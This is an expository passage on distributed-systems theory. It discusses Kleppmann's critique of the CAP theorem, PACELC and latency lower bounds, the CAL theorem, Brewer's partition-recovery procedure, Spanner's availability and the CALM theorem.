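Kleppmann makes this comparison in his partitionable model. Nodes never crash, and each has a clock that can measure timeouts. Links never create or duplicate messages, but they may delay a message for any length of time and may lose infinitely many of them. He replaces "available" with *terminating*, which means that every operation of an algorithm finishes in finite time in every run. A run is *loss-free* if every message eventually arrives. Since links can resend messages automatically, a temporary partition only delays them, and a run counts as partitioned only if the loss lasts forever.

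He then proves three results:

- **Assertion 1:** Every terminating register has a loss-free run in which it is not linearizable.
- **Corollary 2:** No terminating register is linearizable in all loss-free runs.
- **Assertion 3:** No terminating register is eventually consistent in all runs.

The proof of Assertion 1 uses the same run as Gilbert and Lynch's Corollary 1.1. Oslo confirms a write of 9, and Lima then returns the old value, 0, before the network delivers any messages. All the messages arrive later, so the run is loss-free, but it is not linearizable. The partition is temporary, but Oslo and Lima have to respond during it because they cannot determine whether it will end.

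For Assertion 3, the network never delivers anything. A client in Oslo writes 9, and clients in Lima read the register infinitely often without ever seeing the 9.

The task becomes possible if the register has to be eventually consistent only in runs where no messages are lost. Each node keeps its own copy, responds from it immediately and sends every write to all the other nodes. With a fixed rule for choosing between conflicting writes, the copies end up the same.

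Kleppmann's formal definition of eventual consistency needs a small correction. It requires that, for each value written, only finitely many reads fail to reflect it. Taken literally, this would require a register to keep returning 9 after someone has replaced it with 7. The definition could instead require that, if clients write something and then stop writing, all but finitely many reads return the same written value. Assertion 3 still holds under this definition, which also excludes the trivial register that always returns 0.

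Kleppmann makes a more serious mistake when he sums up the contrast. He defines *opportunistic* properties, which apply only to loss-free runs. A register is opportunistically eventually consistent if it is eventually consistent in every loss-free run. It has "opportunistic terminating linearizability" if, in every loss-free run, it is linearizable and all its operations finish. Both properties are possible, but Kleppmann says that only the first is, because Corollary 2 rules out the second, and he calls this the key result of CAP. The central-node algorithm has the second property because it is linearizable and finishes every operation as long as all messages arrive, and the definition doesn't cover other runs. Gilbert and Lynch had already used the algorithm to make this point. Corollary 2 is correct because it requires operations to finish in *every* run, including runs with a permanent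 partition, so only the consistency requirement should be limited to loss-free runs.

With this correction, the results are as follows. The network may lose messages forever in every row except the first.

| What the register must do | Linearizable | Eventually consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Respond eventually and be consistent, if every partition ends | Possible | Possible |
| Respond in every run and be consistent in every run | Impossible (Theorem 1) | Impossible (Assertion 3) |
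| Respond in every run and be consistent in loss-free runs | Impossible (Corollary 2) | Possible |
| Respond and be consistent in loss-free runs | Possible | Possible |

Only the requirements in the third row separate the two kinds of database.

### What Corollary 1.1 already contained

Most of the "impossible" result in the third row was already in the 2002 paper. Gilbert and Lynch's Corollary 1.1 established it for registers without clocks, and Kleppmann himself describes Corollary 2 as a more precise formulation of that result. So his objection applies to people who cite Theorem 1 to compare databases when they could have cited Corollary 1.1, and much less to the paper as a whole.

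Kleppmann adds a comparison with eventual consistency, which Gilbert and Lynch did not make, and a result about clocks. Gilbert and Lynch got around Corollary 1.1 by giving nodes clocks and assuming a known limit on message delay, so their paper leaves open whether clocks alone would be enough. Kleppmann shows that the impossibility still holds when nodes have clocks but message delay has no limit. With a timer, a node can detect that ten seconds have passed, but not whether the message is lost or still on its way.

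### Is the theorem true but useless?

Kleppmann concludes that neither version of CAP is much use. Brewer's version treats consistency, availability and partition tolerance as matters of degree, but it isn't stated formally, so nobody can prove or refute it. Kleppmann calls it a rule of thumb at best. Gilbert and Lynch's version can be proved, but it doesn't use those terms the way engineers do. He recommends that people stop using CAP to justify design decisions.

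He is right about both versions as they stood, but a formal version can be closer to practice. Suppose a register must respond within half a second and a partition may last two seconds. Oslo then has to confirm a write, and Lima has to answer a later read, before the partition ends. Lima returns the old value, so the register is not linearizable. An eventually consistent register can meet the same deadline by responding from its local copy, and it catches up when the network recovers. With a deadline, the argument distinguishes the two kinds of database without assuming a permanent partition.

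Gilbert and Lynch do not seem to have published a reply. Kleppmann thanks Seth Gilbert for discussing the topic with him, and Lynch mentions the later debate in her retrospective but declines to survey it. In *CAP is Good, Actually*, Jaffray (2024) defends the theorem more generally. He thinks writers miss the point when they attack it for not reflecting real systems or introduce it as a deep truth about distributed computing.

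The closest thing to a technical answer is a theorem by Attiya, Enea and Román-Calvo (2025), in *Arbitration-Free Consistency is Available (and Vice Versa)*. They cite Kleppmann's critique and accept that the original proof covers only one kind of consistency and that partitions are a stand-in for delays. They define a system as available if no node ever waits for a message from another node before responding. A node that waits for a partition to end violates this definition however short the partition is, so it doesn't matter whether partitions can last forever.

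Attiya and colleagues also show that the conflict doesn't depend on linearizability's requirement that reads return recent values. Consider two items, x and y, which both start at 0. A client in Oslo sets x to 1 and then reads y, while a client in Lima sets y to 1 and then reads x. If neither node waits for messages, both reads return 0. No single ordering of the four operations can produce this result while preserving the order at each node. The read of y returned 0, so it must come before the write of y. The write of x must then come before the read of x, which should have returned 1. This rules out *sequential consistency*, which requires such an ordering but allows it to ignore real time.

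Their main theorem is that a system that never waits can provide a consistency guarantee if and only if the guarantee doesn't depend on a single order for all operations, including those at nodes that haven't heard from each other. The strongest such guarantee is *causal consistency*, under which anyone who sees an operation also sees the operations that led to it, so nobody sees an answer without the question. The theorem covers counters, sets and transactions as well as registers. Earlier, *CAP theorem* (Muñoz Escoí, de Juan Marín and colleagues, 2019) had also distinguished the guarantees that CAP rules out from those it allows.

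This definition of availability also has a drawback, because it ignores how long a database waits. A database that waits a millisecond for a machine in the same room counts as unavailable, just like one that waits a week.

*Complete CALM* changes the definition of consistency instead. It requires that, whatever the two sides of a partition do, it must still be possible to bring them to a common state. A system can meet this requirement even if the partition never ends, because the two sides don't have to actually reach that state. This avoids the difficulty in Assertion 3.

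Kleppmann's complaint that the formal definition of availability doesn't match practice is fair for large data centres. The University of Washington notes point out that many data-centre systems keep working as long as a majority of nodes can communicate, and that operators can redirect clients to that majority. Few users of these systems need an isolated node to respond. But a calendar on a phone has to work on a plane, where the phone is an isolated node and can't reach a majority. Gilbert and Lynch's definition fits this case, and their result means that the calendar will sometimes show out-of-date appointments. Kleppmann may agree. In Antithesis' podcast episode *Re-Designing Data-Intensive Applications* (2026), he and Chris Riccomini discuss whether to retire CAP in favour of "offline availability".

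## From yes or no to how much: PACELC and latency bounds

Gilbert and Lynch's central-node register is both linearizable and available on a network that never loses a message, so the CAP theorem doesn't constrain its design there. But a client in Lima may still wait 210 milliseconds for the central node's answer, when a local copy could have answered at once. For a web shop, that everyday wait can matter more than a rare partition.

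Daniel Abadi, a database researcher then at Yale, built a replacement for CAP around this wait. He proposed PACELC (pronounced "pass-elk") in 2010 and developed it in 2012. If there is a partition (P), a system has to trade availability (A) against consistency (C). Else (E), it has to trade latency (L), the time an operation takes to return a response, against consistency (C).

### A choice without a partition

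Abadi argues that the second trade-off is always present in a database that has to be highly available. Some machine will eventually fail, so the designers must keep copies of the data on others, and to survive the loss of a whole data centre the copies have to be far apart. He then goes through the ways of sending out an update:

- **To all copies at once.** Two updates may reach different copies in different orders, and the copies then disagree. They can agree on an order first, but that takes extra messages.
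- **To a master copy first.** If the master waits for the other copies before confirming, writes are slow. If it doesn't wait, the other copies may return outdated values. Sending every read to the master avoids this, but it is slow for distant clients.
- **To any copy first.** The same problems arise, and the database also has to resolve conflicts between updates that started in different places.

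Each option adds latency or weakens consistency. The CAP trade-off arises only during a partition, but this one arises whenever a failure is possible, because that possibility is the reason for keeping copies of the data.

Abadi complained that many designers had misread CAP as a restriction on normal operation and built needlessly limited databases. CAP allows full consistency and availability while the network works, so it can't justify returning outdated values then. His best evidence was PNUTS, a database that Yahoo built for its web pages. PNUTS answers reads from any copy, which may be out of date even when nothing is wrong. Yet if a partition cuts off an item's master copy, PNUTS refuses to update that item. It would be odd to give up some consistency and some availability if the only reason to sacrifice one were to keep the other, but Yahoo gave up consistency to make the database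 faster.

In Abadi's notation, PNUTS is PC/EL because it favours consistency during a partition and latency otherwise. Amazon's Dynamo is PA/EL in its default configuration. VoltDB is PC/EC because it maintains consistency in both cases.

These labels are loose. For PNUTS, "PC" means only that the system becomes no less consistent during a partition than it already was. Abadi classifies MongoDB as PA/EC, although the smaller side of a partition stops responding, which makes the system unavailable by Gilbert and Lynch's definition. PACELC, like Brewer's conjecture, also began without a proof. Abadi supports the second trade-off by surveying known designs, which doesn't rule out an undiscovered design that avoids it.

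### Two sites 100 milliseconds apart

Proofs about the second trade-off were published well before Abadi described it. Suppose every message between Oslo and Lima takes exactly 100 milliseconds, and a register starts at 0. A client asks Oslo to write 9, and Oslo confirms after 40 milliseconds. At that moment another client asks Lima to read the register, and Lima answers 50 milliseconds later. Only 90 milliseconds have passed since the write began, so news of the write can't have reached Lima. Lima returns 0, which means the register is not linearizable. To prevent this, the longest write and the longest read must together take at least 100 milliseconds.

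Sequential consistency, which ignores real time, would accept Lima's answer, because its single order of operations could put the read first. But the same bound still holds, so if d is the message delay, the worst-case times for a read and a write add up to at least d. The bound goes back to *PRAM* (Sandberg and Lipton, 1988), and *Sequential Consistency versus Linearizability* (Attiya and Welch, 1994) made its timing assumptions precise.

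The proof uses the run in which Oslo sets x and then reads y, while Lima sets y and then reads x. If a write and a read together take less than d, both clients finish before any message arrives. Both reads then return the starting value, which cannot happen in any single order of these operations.

Attiya and Welch give the nodes perfectly synchronized clocks and a network that loses nothing and always takes exactly d. Favourable assumptions make a lower bound stronger, because nodes that can't beat it with perfect clocks can't beat it with poor ones. They also allow algorithms that meet the bound exactly:

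- **Local reads.** To write 9, Oslo sends the value to every node and waits 100 milliseconds. It then changes its own copy and confirms the write, just as the other nodes receive the value and change theirs. Any node can answer a read immediately from its own copy.
- **Local writes.** Oslo sends the value and confirms immediately. Every read waits 100 milliseconds before looking at the local copy.

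Both registers are linearizable. With nine reads for every write, the first has an average latency of 10 milliseconds and the second 90, so the choice matters even though their read and write latencies add up to the same total. *Linearizable read/write objects* (Mavronicolas and Roth, 1999) showed that intermediate splits are also possible, such as 30 milliseconds for a read and 70 for a write.

These algorithms use clocks instead of acknowledgements, so a message that takes 101 milliseconds can break them without anyone noticing. Practical databases wait for acknowledgements, which takes longer. A database like Dynamo can answer reads locally if every write waits for all the copies, but each write then takes a full round trip, or 200 milliseconds. If the database has to keep working when some machines fail, it can wait for a majority instead, but then reads and writes both take at least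 200 milliseconds.

### When delays vary

In real systems, message delays vary and clocks disagree. In a second setting, Attiya and Welch let each message take between d − u and d, where u is the uncertainty in the delay. If messages take between 60 and 100 milliseconds, d is 100 milliseconds and u is 40. The clocks run at the correct rate but may show different times.

In this setting, the worst-case time for a write to a linearizable register is at least u/2, or 20 milliseconds, if at least two nodes write and a third reads. The worst-case time for a read is at least u/4, or 10 milliseconds, if at least two nodes read and another writes. Kleppmann credits Mavronicolas and Roth with raising the bound for reads to u/2.

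The proof for writes shifts events in time in a way no node can detect. Suppose writes always took less than 20 milliseconds. Oslo writes 1 at time 0, Lima writes 2 at 20 milliseconds, and Nairobi reads the register at 40 milliseconds and correctly returns 2. Now suppose everything in Oslo happens 20 milliseconds later and everything in Lima 20 milliseconds earlier, with their clocks adjusted to match. If the original delays were suitable, every message still takes between 60 and 100 milliseconds. Each node sees the same events at the same clock readings, so Nairobi still returns 2. But Lima's write now finishes before Oslo's begins, so a linearizable register would have to return 1.

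No such bound applies to sequential consistency, because it doesn't require operations by different clients to appear in real-time order. Attiya and Welch give one sequentially consistent algorithm in which reads are instant and writes take at most 2d, and another in which writes are instant and reads take at most 2d. Neither algorithm uses the values of d or u. When reads are instant, a client in Lima may still read 0 slightly after a client in Nairobi has read 9.

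So linearizability can require higher latency than sequential consistency when clocks are imperfect, but the two require the same latency when clocks are perfect. Attiya and Welch find this somewhat surprising. It is also a reason for caution when comparing two guarantees, since the answer here depends on an assumption about clocks that appears in neither definition.

Imperfect clocks also raise the bound on the sum. For linearizable algorithms with certain symmetries, Mavronicolas and Roth prove that the worst-case read and write times add up to at least d plus half the smaller of u and the greatest difference between clocks. With clocks that agree to within 10 milliseconds, Oslo and Lima would need at least 105 milliseconds instead of 100.

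### A proof of PACELC

These bounds don't carry over directly to the asynchronous network of Gilbert and Lynch's first theorem. A node in that network may take any amount of time to complete a step, so worst-case latency is unbounded even if every message arrives promptly. *Proving PACELC* (Golab, 2018) avoids this problem by making a claim about individual runs. In its model, nodes never fail and can't read a clock, but an outside observer records the time of every event.

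Golab's theorem applies to any register that is consistent in every run. Suppose that in some run, one node's write of a new value overlaps another node's read, both operations finish, and no message takes less than time d. If the write takes time w and the read takes time r, then r + w ≥ d.

The proof has two cases. If the read returns the new value, information about the write must have reached the reader before it answered. Otherwise we could shift the read to finish before the write began without either node detecting the change, and the read would return a value that had not yet been written. If the read returns the old value, information about the read must have reached the writer before it confirmed the write. Otherwise we could shift the write to finish before the read began, and the read would wrongly return the old value. In both cases, at least one message travelled between the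 start of one operation and the end of the other. Since the operations overlap, that interval is at most r + w.

This covers *every* run of the stated kind, whereas a worst-case bound implies only that some run is slow. The restriction to overlapping operations is necessary because Oslo and Lima could pass a token back and forth and let only its holder read or write. Oslo could then write instantly and hand over the token, and an hour later Lima could read instantly. Only a client at the site without the token would have to wait.

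Golab derives the CAP theorem from this bound. Suppose a register were always available and consistent, even when the network loses every message. A client in Oslo writes 9, and as soon as Oslo confirms, a client in Lima reads the register. Both operations finish, say in three seconds total, and the read returns 9. During those three seconds, the nodes can't distinguish lost messages from slow ones, so the same thing could happen on a network that delivers every message after ten seconds. If the read instead begins just before Oslo's confirmation, the operations overlap, and by the bound their durations must total at least ten seconds. They total only three, so no such register can exist.

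Together, the two theorems are Golab's formal version of PACELC. In runs with a partition, no system can always be both consistent and available. In runs without one, no consistent system can always keep the latency of every operation below d/2, because an overlapping read and write would then take less than d in total.

Golab's derivation of CAP, like the original proof, assumes the network can lose messages forever, so Kleppmann's objection about permanent partitions applies to it too. But the latency bound doesn't need this assumption. Suppose a partition lasts three days, nodes keep resending their messages, and a write and a read start on opposite sides as it begins. No message crosses before the partition ends, so by the same argument the two operations together take at least three days. Under Gilbert and Lynch's definition, a register that waits this long is still available. The bound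 gives the length of the wait, so the people running the service can decide whether it is acceptable. A latency limit is also easier to test than a guarantee of eventual response, because the limit is a safety property.

### Delay-sensitivity

Kleppmann's proposed replacement for CAP, in his 2015 critique, makes network delay the only kind of fault. If nodes resend lost messages, a temporary partition is just a long delay. He then asks how an operation's latency changes as the delay d grows. It is *delay-sensitive*, written O(d), if latency grows in proportion to d, and *delay-independent*, written O(1), if the network makes no difference. Kleppmann collects the lowest possible latencies from earlier work:

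| Consistency | Write | Read |
|---|---|---|
| Linearizable | O(d) | O(d) |
| Sequential | O(d) | O(1) |
| Causal | O(1) | O(1) |

In the second row, an application with many writes can instead have fast writes and slow reads. Causal consistency lets a node answer every request from its own copy.

The first row depends on more assumptions than the table shows. Attiya and Welch's separate bounds for linearizable reads and writes are in terms of the uncertainty u, not the delay d. Kleppmann replaces u with d because congestion and resending can make the slowest message far slower than the fastest, which makes u nearly as large as d. He also assumes that clocks are not synchronized. With good clocks and a steady network, the entry for linearizable reads would be wrong, because the local-read algorithm answers them instantly.

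The notation also hides constant factors, so a write that takes 100 milliseconds and one that takes 200 have the same entry. This is reasonable because Kleppmann wants to find out what happens when the network gets much worse. Suppose a service must respond within 500 milliseconds and its writes need one round trip. If the one-way delay rises from 100 milliseconds to 300, writes go from taking 200 milliseconds to 600 and all miss the limit, although there is no partition and no message has been lost. Delay-independent operations are unaffected. Kleppmann would define availability as the percentage of requests that succeed within such a limit.

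A single d is a simplification, because delays differ between pairs of nodes. If all writes go through a leader, the relevant delay is the client's delay to the leader. If an algorithm waits for the fastest majority, the relevant delay is to the slowest node in that majority, so losing contact with a distant minority does not affect it. Kleppmann calls his framework a first draft and suggests that future work replace the single number with a probability distribution.

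### The CAL theorem

In *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem*, Lee, Bateni and colleagues (2021) present the CAL theorem, an equation that relates consistency, availability and latency. They use "latency" for how late an update reaches another node and "unavailability" for the time a client waits.

In their setting, a node stamps each client's request with the time on its own clock, and every node processes events in the order of their timestamps. Three quantities describe a run, each of them a maximum over the relevant events:

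- **Inconsistency** is the difference between an update's timestamp at the node that receives it and its timestamp at the node where the client made it.
- **Unavailability** is the time between a client's request to read and the moment when the node processes it.
- **Apparent latency** is the time on the receiving node's clock when an update arrives, minus the update's original timestamp.

Apparent latency includes network delay, computing time and any difference between the nodes' clocks. Lee and colleagues combine these because a node that receives a message can't separate them, but it can measure their total by comparing the message's timestamp with its own clock.

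Under the theorem, the worst-case unavailability for two nodes is either latency minus inconsistency or the processing offset, whichever is larger. The processing offset is the time a node may have to hold back its own clients' writes to keep events in order. With more nodes, the node with the largest difference between latency and inconsistency determines the result.

This order protects causal consistency. In an example from Lee and colleagues, Sally posts that her son is missing and later that he has been found, and Joe replies that this is good news. A reader who receives Joe's reply but not Sally's second post would think Joe was glad that the boy was missing. For a simple bulletin board like this one, the offset can be zero, and only latency and inconsistency matter.

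Suppose the latency is 100 milliseconds and a client in Lima asks to read the register at exactly noon. If Lima tolerates no inconsistency, its answer must include every update that Oslo stamped at noon or earlier. The last of these arrives 100 milliseconds after noon, so the client waits that long. Now suppose the system adds 60 milliseconds to the timestamp of every update it sends to Lima. The noon read then needs to include only updates that clients in Oslo made at least 60 milliseconds before noon. The last of these arrives 40 milliseconds after noon, so the client waits only that long. If Lima tolerates 100 milliseconds of inconsistency, it can answer at once.

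CAP is the limiting case, in which latency grows without bound and inconsistency or unavailability must therefore do the same. If an hour-long partition delays updates by up to an hour, Lima can make its clients wait an hour, let its copy fall an hour behind, or split the hour between the two.

The definitions don't quite work for a partition that never ends. If Oslo's update never arrives, inconsistency is infinite by definition, even if Lima refuses to answer and so never shows anyone an outdated value. Latency minus inconsistency is then infinity minus infinity, which Lee and colleagues leave undefined. So the theorem contains CAP as a limit of longer and longer partitions, but doesn't properly describe a permanent one.

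Lee and colleagues also define consistency differently. They consider linearizability too strong for most applications, and their "strong consistency" means zero inconsistency between timestamps. Suppose Oslo's clock is a second fast. A client writes 9 there at noon, and Oslo stamps the write 12:00:01. Half a second after noon, a client in Lima reads the register and gets 0, because the read's timestamp is earlier than the write's. The nodes agree that the read came first, although the write actually did. If Oslo had already confirmed the write, a linearizable register would have had to return 9. Anyone who uses the theorem has to accept the order given by the clocks.

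### Using the equation, and relying on a limit

The equation lets an engineer calculate what a design needs. If clients may wait at most 50 milliseconds and copies may differ by at most 30 milliseconds, the network and clocks must keep apparent latency at or below 80 milliseconds. If they can't, the engineer knows how much to relax one of the requirements. An earlier attempt to quantify CAP, by Haifeng Yu and Amin Vahdat, used the fraction of requests that succeed and the fraction of writes that are out of order. According to *Consistency vs. Availability in Distributed Real-Time Systems* (Lee, Akella and colleagues, 2023), calculating one from the other is NP-hard, meaning no efficient general method is known. When everything is measured as a length of time, the calculation requires only subtraction and taking a maximum.

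The 2023 paper applies the theorem to vehicles, where different functions need different choices. Self-driving cars at a crossing must agree on whose turn it is before any enters, so they should wait when messages are slow. A brake pedal has to work immediately, even if the car's camera system has not yet reported what is in front of the car.

All such calculations need a limit on latency, which Paladino, Li and Lee (2026) concede in *Maxwait* is difficult to guarantee in most practical systems. In their design, the engineer chooses how long a node waits for messages from the others before going ahead without them. If this wait is at least as long as the true maximum latency, every node processes events in the same order. If the wait is too short and a message arrives late, the node detects this from the message's timestamp and runs a procedure the engineer wrote for that case.

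The engineer can also make the system wait forever, which needs no limit on latency but gives up any guarantee of a response. Paladino and colleagues recommend this for a remotely controlled aircraft door. Opening the door while its emergency slide is armed inflates the slide, so the door should stay shut until a camera system reports whether there is a ramp outside, however long that takes.

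## How designers used and misused the theorem

The theorem rules out a perfect database but leaves designers to choose among imperfect ones. In 2012 Brewer looked back at how they had chosen and wrote that the "2 of 3" formulation had always been misleading, but had served its purpose of opening designers' minds to a wider range of systems. His earlier case for looser databases had been poorly received because people loved the strict guarantees of traditional ones.

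Brewer wrote that CAP rules out only a tiny part of the design space, perfect consistency and availability during a partition. Partitions are rare, so a system has little reason to give up either property the rest of the time. A system can also choose between consistency and availability separately for each operation, user or piece of data. Facebook, for example, sent a user's reads to a distant master copy for 20 seconds after the user changed a page, then back to a closer copy that might be out of date.

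### Detect, restrict, repair

Brewer's procedure for handling a partition starts with a timeout. Suppose Oslo sends Lima a message and gets no reply within a set time. Oslo must then either cancel the operation, which reduces availability, or go ahead, which risks inconsistency. Retrying only postpones the decision. In practice, then, a partition is a missed deadline, and Oslo may detect one while Lima doesn't.

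After the timeout, the node enters a restricted mode. To design this mode, engineers list the system's invariants, the rules its data should always satisfy, and check every operation against every invariant. If an operation could break a rule, they decide whether to forbid, delay or modify it, or to allow it and accept the risk. For example, a shop might accept orders during a partition but charge credit cards after it ends, a delay customers would hardly notice.

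When communication returns, the system has to bring both sides to the same state and make up for mistakes that have already affected people. Each side keeps a log of what it did, so the system can combine the logs and find the broken invariants. If it shipped an order twice, it might send the customer an apology and a discount coupon.

Brewer's main example is a cash machine. It offers deposits, withdrawals and balance checks, and the invariant is that no balance should fall below zero. Only withdrawals can break this rule. A bank could block withdrawals whenever a machine loses contact, but it would lose revenue, so banks let an isolated machine pay out up to a limit, say $200. Suppose an account holds $300 and a customer takes $200 from each of two isolated machines. When the connection returns, the bank subtracts both amounts, in either order, and finds a balance of −$100. It then charges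 a fee and expects repayment.

The bank's risk is limited, but it can exceed $200. Isolated machines can't share a limit, so a customer who reached ten of them could withdraw $200 from each, or $2,000 in total.

The procedure also requires designers to know all their invariants. Brewer points out that in a consistent system, invariants tend to hold even if nobody has written them down. A bank with one simple rule about balances can give up consistency more easily than a company whose software has accumulated hundreds of unstated rules.

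### Different guarantees for different parts

Gilbert and Lynch published their own retrospective in the same year. They present CAP as one case of a general conflict between safety and liveness, which no system can guarantee together if its parts are unreliable enough. The 1985 result about machines that can't be sure of agreeing on a value is another case, and it led researchers to ask how much agreement is still possible. In *k-set agreement*, the machines may settle on up to k different values instead of one. On an asynchronous network, this is possible if and only if at most k − 1 machines crash. If two of five machines may crash, for example, the group can always narrow its proposals to three values, but not always to two. This result is more useful to a designer than knowing only that full agreement is impossible.

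Gilbert and Lynch describe several ways to design systems within the limits of CAP. Google's lock service Chubby always stays consistent and is as available as the network allows. Web caches are always available and keep their data as consistent as the network allows. Other systems adjust the balance between consistency and availability as they run. For example, an airline can sell seats from slightly old data while a plane is nearly empty, but needs more accurate data as the plane fills.

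Designers can also divide a system into parts with different guarantees. In an online shop, the shopping cart can always respond, even if it occasionally loses an update, while billing has to be correct. Browsing can use old data even if purchases can't. A classified-ads site can keep Californian ads on the west coast, where most of their readers are, and accept worse service for New Yorkers who look at them.

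Such a system may guarantee neither consistency nor availability overall and still give each part what it needs, so the labels CP and AP are of little use for describing the whole system. A drawback, which Gilbert and Lynch concede, is that the precise guarantees of a divided system are not always clear.

### Spanner

Spanner, Google's worldwide database, keeps several copies of its data and needs a majority of them to agree to each update. During a partition, clients on the minority side can't make updates, so Spanner is not available in the theorem's sense. Brewer, by then a vice president at Google, argued in *Spanner, TrueTime and the CAP Theorem* (2017) that it is still "effectively CA", because outages are so rare that users can ignore them.

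He reports that Spanner is available more than 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of failure a year. Users' own mistakes, such as overloading the database, caused 52.5% of internal incidents. Software bugs caused 13.3% and network problems 7.6%. These figures count every incident equally, including many that caused no outage. The two biggest outages came from software bugs, and no large outage had come from the network.

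Brewer attributes Spanner's availability mostly to Google's private network, which typically connects each data centre through at least three independent fibres, and to years of operational improvements. He says TrueTime, Spanner's system of synchronized clocks, hardly helps with availability, although many people assumed it was how Spanner gets around CAP. Operational improvements can make a large difference. An early report on Chubby listed nine outages of at least 30 seconds in 700 days, six of them related to the network. Chubby later reached 99.99958% availability, or about two minutes of such outages a year.

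Brewer judges whether users can ignore outages by whether they write code to handle them, and he says Google's own teams treat Spanner as highly available. This is good evidence that the teams trust Spanner, but a rare outage will hurt teams without such code the most. Chubby's engineers have deliberately caused outages since 2009 to find out which systems depend on it.

Brewer admits to some bias because he works for Google and likes Spanner. He notes that few organisations control a whole long-distance network, so others can't easily copy the result. In *NewSQL database systems are failing to guarantee consistency, and I blame Spanner* (2018), Abadi blames Spanner's influence for newer databases that don't deliver the consistency they should.

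### Programs that need no coordination

Google changed the network, but Joseph Hellerstein, a database researcher at Berkeley, instead asked which programs can do without coordination, so that machines never have to wait for one another to agree. In 2010 he proposed an answer now known as the CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity").

*Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) explains it with two similar tasks. The first is to detect deadlocks, in which database transactions wait for each other in a circle. Each machine knows about some of the waits. A machine that finds a complete circle can report it immediately, because no further information will make the circle disappear. The second task is to find garbage, meaning objects in memory that the program can no longer reach through any chain of references. A machine that knows of no chain to an object must hear from all the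 other machines before it can safely delete the object, because one of them may hold a reference that completes a chain.

Deadlock detection is *monotonic*, which means more input can only add to the output. Formally, a program P is monotonic if P(S) ⊆ P(T) whenever S ⊆ T. According to the CALM theorem, several machines can run a program consistently without coordination if and only if the program is monotonic.

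Like CAP, CALM began as a conjecture without exact definitions. Ameloot, Neven and Van den Bussche (2010), in *Relational transducers for declarative networking*, supplied them and found that the conjecture was false as worded. It equated coordination-free programs with those that can be written in the query language Datalog, but some monotonic queries take too long for any Datalog program to compute. The conjecture turned out to be true with "monotonic" in place of "Datalog".

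The hardest term to define was "coordination". Ameloot and colleagues call a program coordination-free if, for every input, there is at least one way to distribute the data so that the machines produce the whole answer without reading any messages. Forbidding all messages would be too strict, because machines may need to exchange data.

Their proof that such a program must be monotonic is another indistinguishability argument. Suppose the program outputs a fact t on some input. When the data is distributed in the favourable way, some machine outputs t before reading a message. If the input also includes more data, all of it on a different machine, the first machine starts with the same local data, so it still outputs t and can't retract it. A consistent program gives the same answer however the data is distributed, so t must be part of the correct answer for the larger input too. Extra data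 therefore never removes anything from the answer.

The other direction is easier. For a monotonic query, every machine can forward all its data and keep outputting whatever follows from what it has received, and none of this output will turn out to be wrong.

Hellerstein and Alvaro conclude that monotonic programs can have all three CAP properties. This doesn't contradict Gilbert and Lynch, because "consistent" here means only that the outcome doesn't depend on the order messages arrive in. A shopping cart can meet this requirement by storing additions and deletions as two growing sets. The cart's copies merge these sets when they are in contact. A customer may still see an old version of the cart, which linearizability would forbid. Checkout is not monotonic in this design, since an update that arrives late would change the purchase. One remedy is for the customer's browser to send a list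 of all earlier updates with the checkout request, so that each copy can wait until it has received them all.

The CALM theorem depends on its setting as much as CAP does. Zinn, Green and Ludäscher (2012), in *Win-Move is Coordination-Free (Sometimes)*, show that machines can compute some non-monotonic queries without coordination if they have information about how the data is distributed. For instance, if a machine is told that any direct reference to an object would be stored on it, it can establish by itself that there are none. *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014) finds that the "only if" half of the theorem fails when machines work in synchronized rounds and broadcast their messages.

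Hellerstein and Alvaro concede that their theorem doesn't help programmers find a monotonic version of a program. *Complete CALM* is more constructive because it identifies which irrevocable decisions a specification requires. In an election, voters can cast their ballots during a partition, since each ballot is one person's decision. But closing the polls excludes votes that may still be on their way. While applying the framework, Hellerstein also found that a published algorithm for highly available transactions assigned timestamps too early.

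### An excuse for weak databases

In 2010, Michael Stonebraker, a database researcher at MIT, complained in *Errors in Database Systems, Eventual Consistency, and the CAP Theorem* that builders of "NoSQL" databases were using the theorem to justify giving up consistency. Most of these databases don't support transactions across several machines. James Hamilton, an engineer at Amazon, agreed in *Stonebraker on CAP Theorem and Databases* that many of their builders had argued that CAP forced them to adopt eventual consistency.

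Stonebraker lists eight kinds of failure and argues that CAP is irrelevant to three of them: faulty updates by an application, bugs that crash every copy in turn, and disasters that destroy a whole site. Most of the others affect a single machine, and many algorithms can handle them. Partitions are rare, and when a long-distance network splits, the split usually isolates a small part. The majority can carry on while the small part waits. He concludes that it is unwise to give up consistency all the time to keep a few nodes available during rare partitions.

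Stonebraker's argument is a good one against citing CAP as a reason for permanent inconsistency, but he supports his claim about partitions only with his own experience. Google's figures suggest that whether the claim holds depends on the network. Six of Chubby's nine early outages were network-related, compared with under 8% of Spanner's incidents. Stonebraker also disclosed ties to four startups that made or used database technology, and he recommended newer databases such as VoltDB. The company behind VoltDB repeated the charge in *Clarifications On The CAP Theorem And Data-Related Errors* (2010).

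Stonebraker's advice to "give up P" drew objections. *CAP confusion* (2010), a blog post, agrees that CAP leaves out important tensions but disputes his account of partition tolerance. Another post, *You Can't Sacrifice Partition Tolerance*, treats the label "CA" as a sign that a database's developers don't understand the theorem. Much of this dispute is about terminology, because the design Stonebraker recommends is not "available" as Gilbert and Lynch define the word. Brewer later suggested that "CA" should mean that partitions are far less likely than other serious failures.

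Speed was also a better reason than CAP for NoSQL builders to choose weak consistency, as Abadi argued. Hellerstein and Alvaro cite measurements in which leading data stores spent up to 90% of their time waiting for coordination, while one that avoided it ran over a hundred times faster. Hamilton could agree with Stonebraker about CAP and still want less coordination; Hellerstein and Alvaro also quote his advice to "batter the consistency mechanisms down to a minimum".

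### Which features helped and which misled

The theorem was most useful to designers who studied its proof and assumptions. Brewer built his procedure around the moment when a system has to choose, which the run in the proof identifies. Others changed the explicit assumptions. Google made partitions rarer, and Hellerstein replaced linearizability with a weaker requirement that some programs can always meet. Because the proof covers every algorithm, none of them had to look for a protocol that would avoid the choice.

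The slogan was much less helpful once it had won designers' attention. It presents an assumption about the network as a third option, and it suggests that designers make one permanent choice for a whole system. Abadi describes database architects splitting into two camps over that choice. Alaric Snell-Pym's company sold a database that stays consistent until something fails and then degrades gradually. He commented in CACM, a computing magazine, that people "too blinded by the CAP theorem" might not consider such a design.

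The formal definition of availability is partly to blame, because designers could not use it to compare a database like Spanner with one that goes down every afternoon.

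## What must be defined before a trade-off claim can be proved

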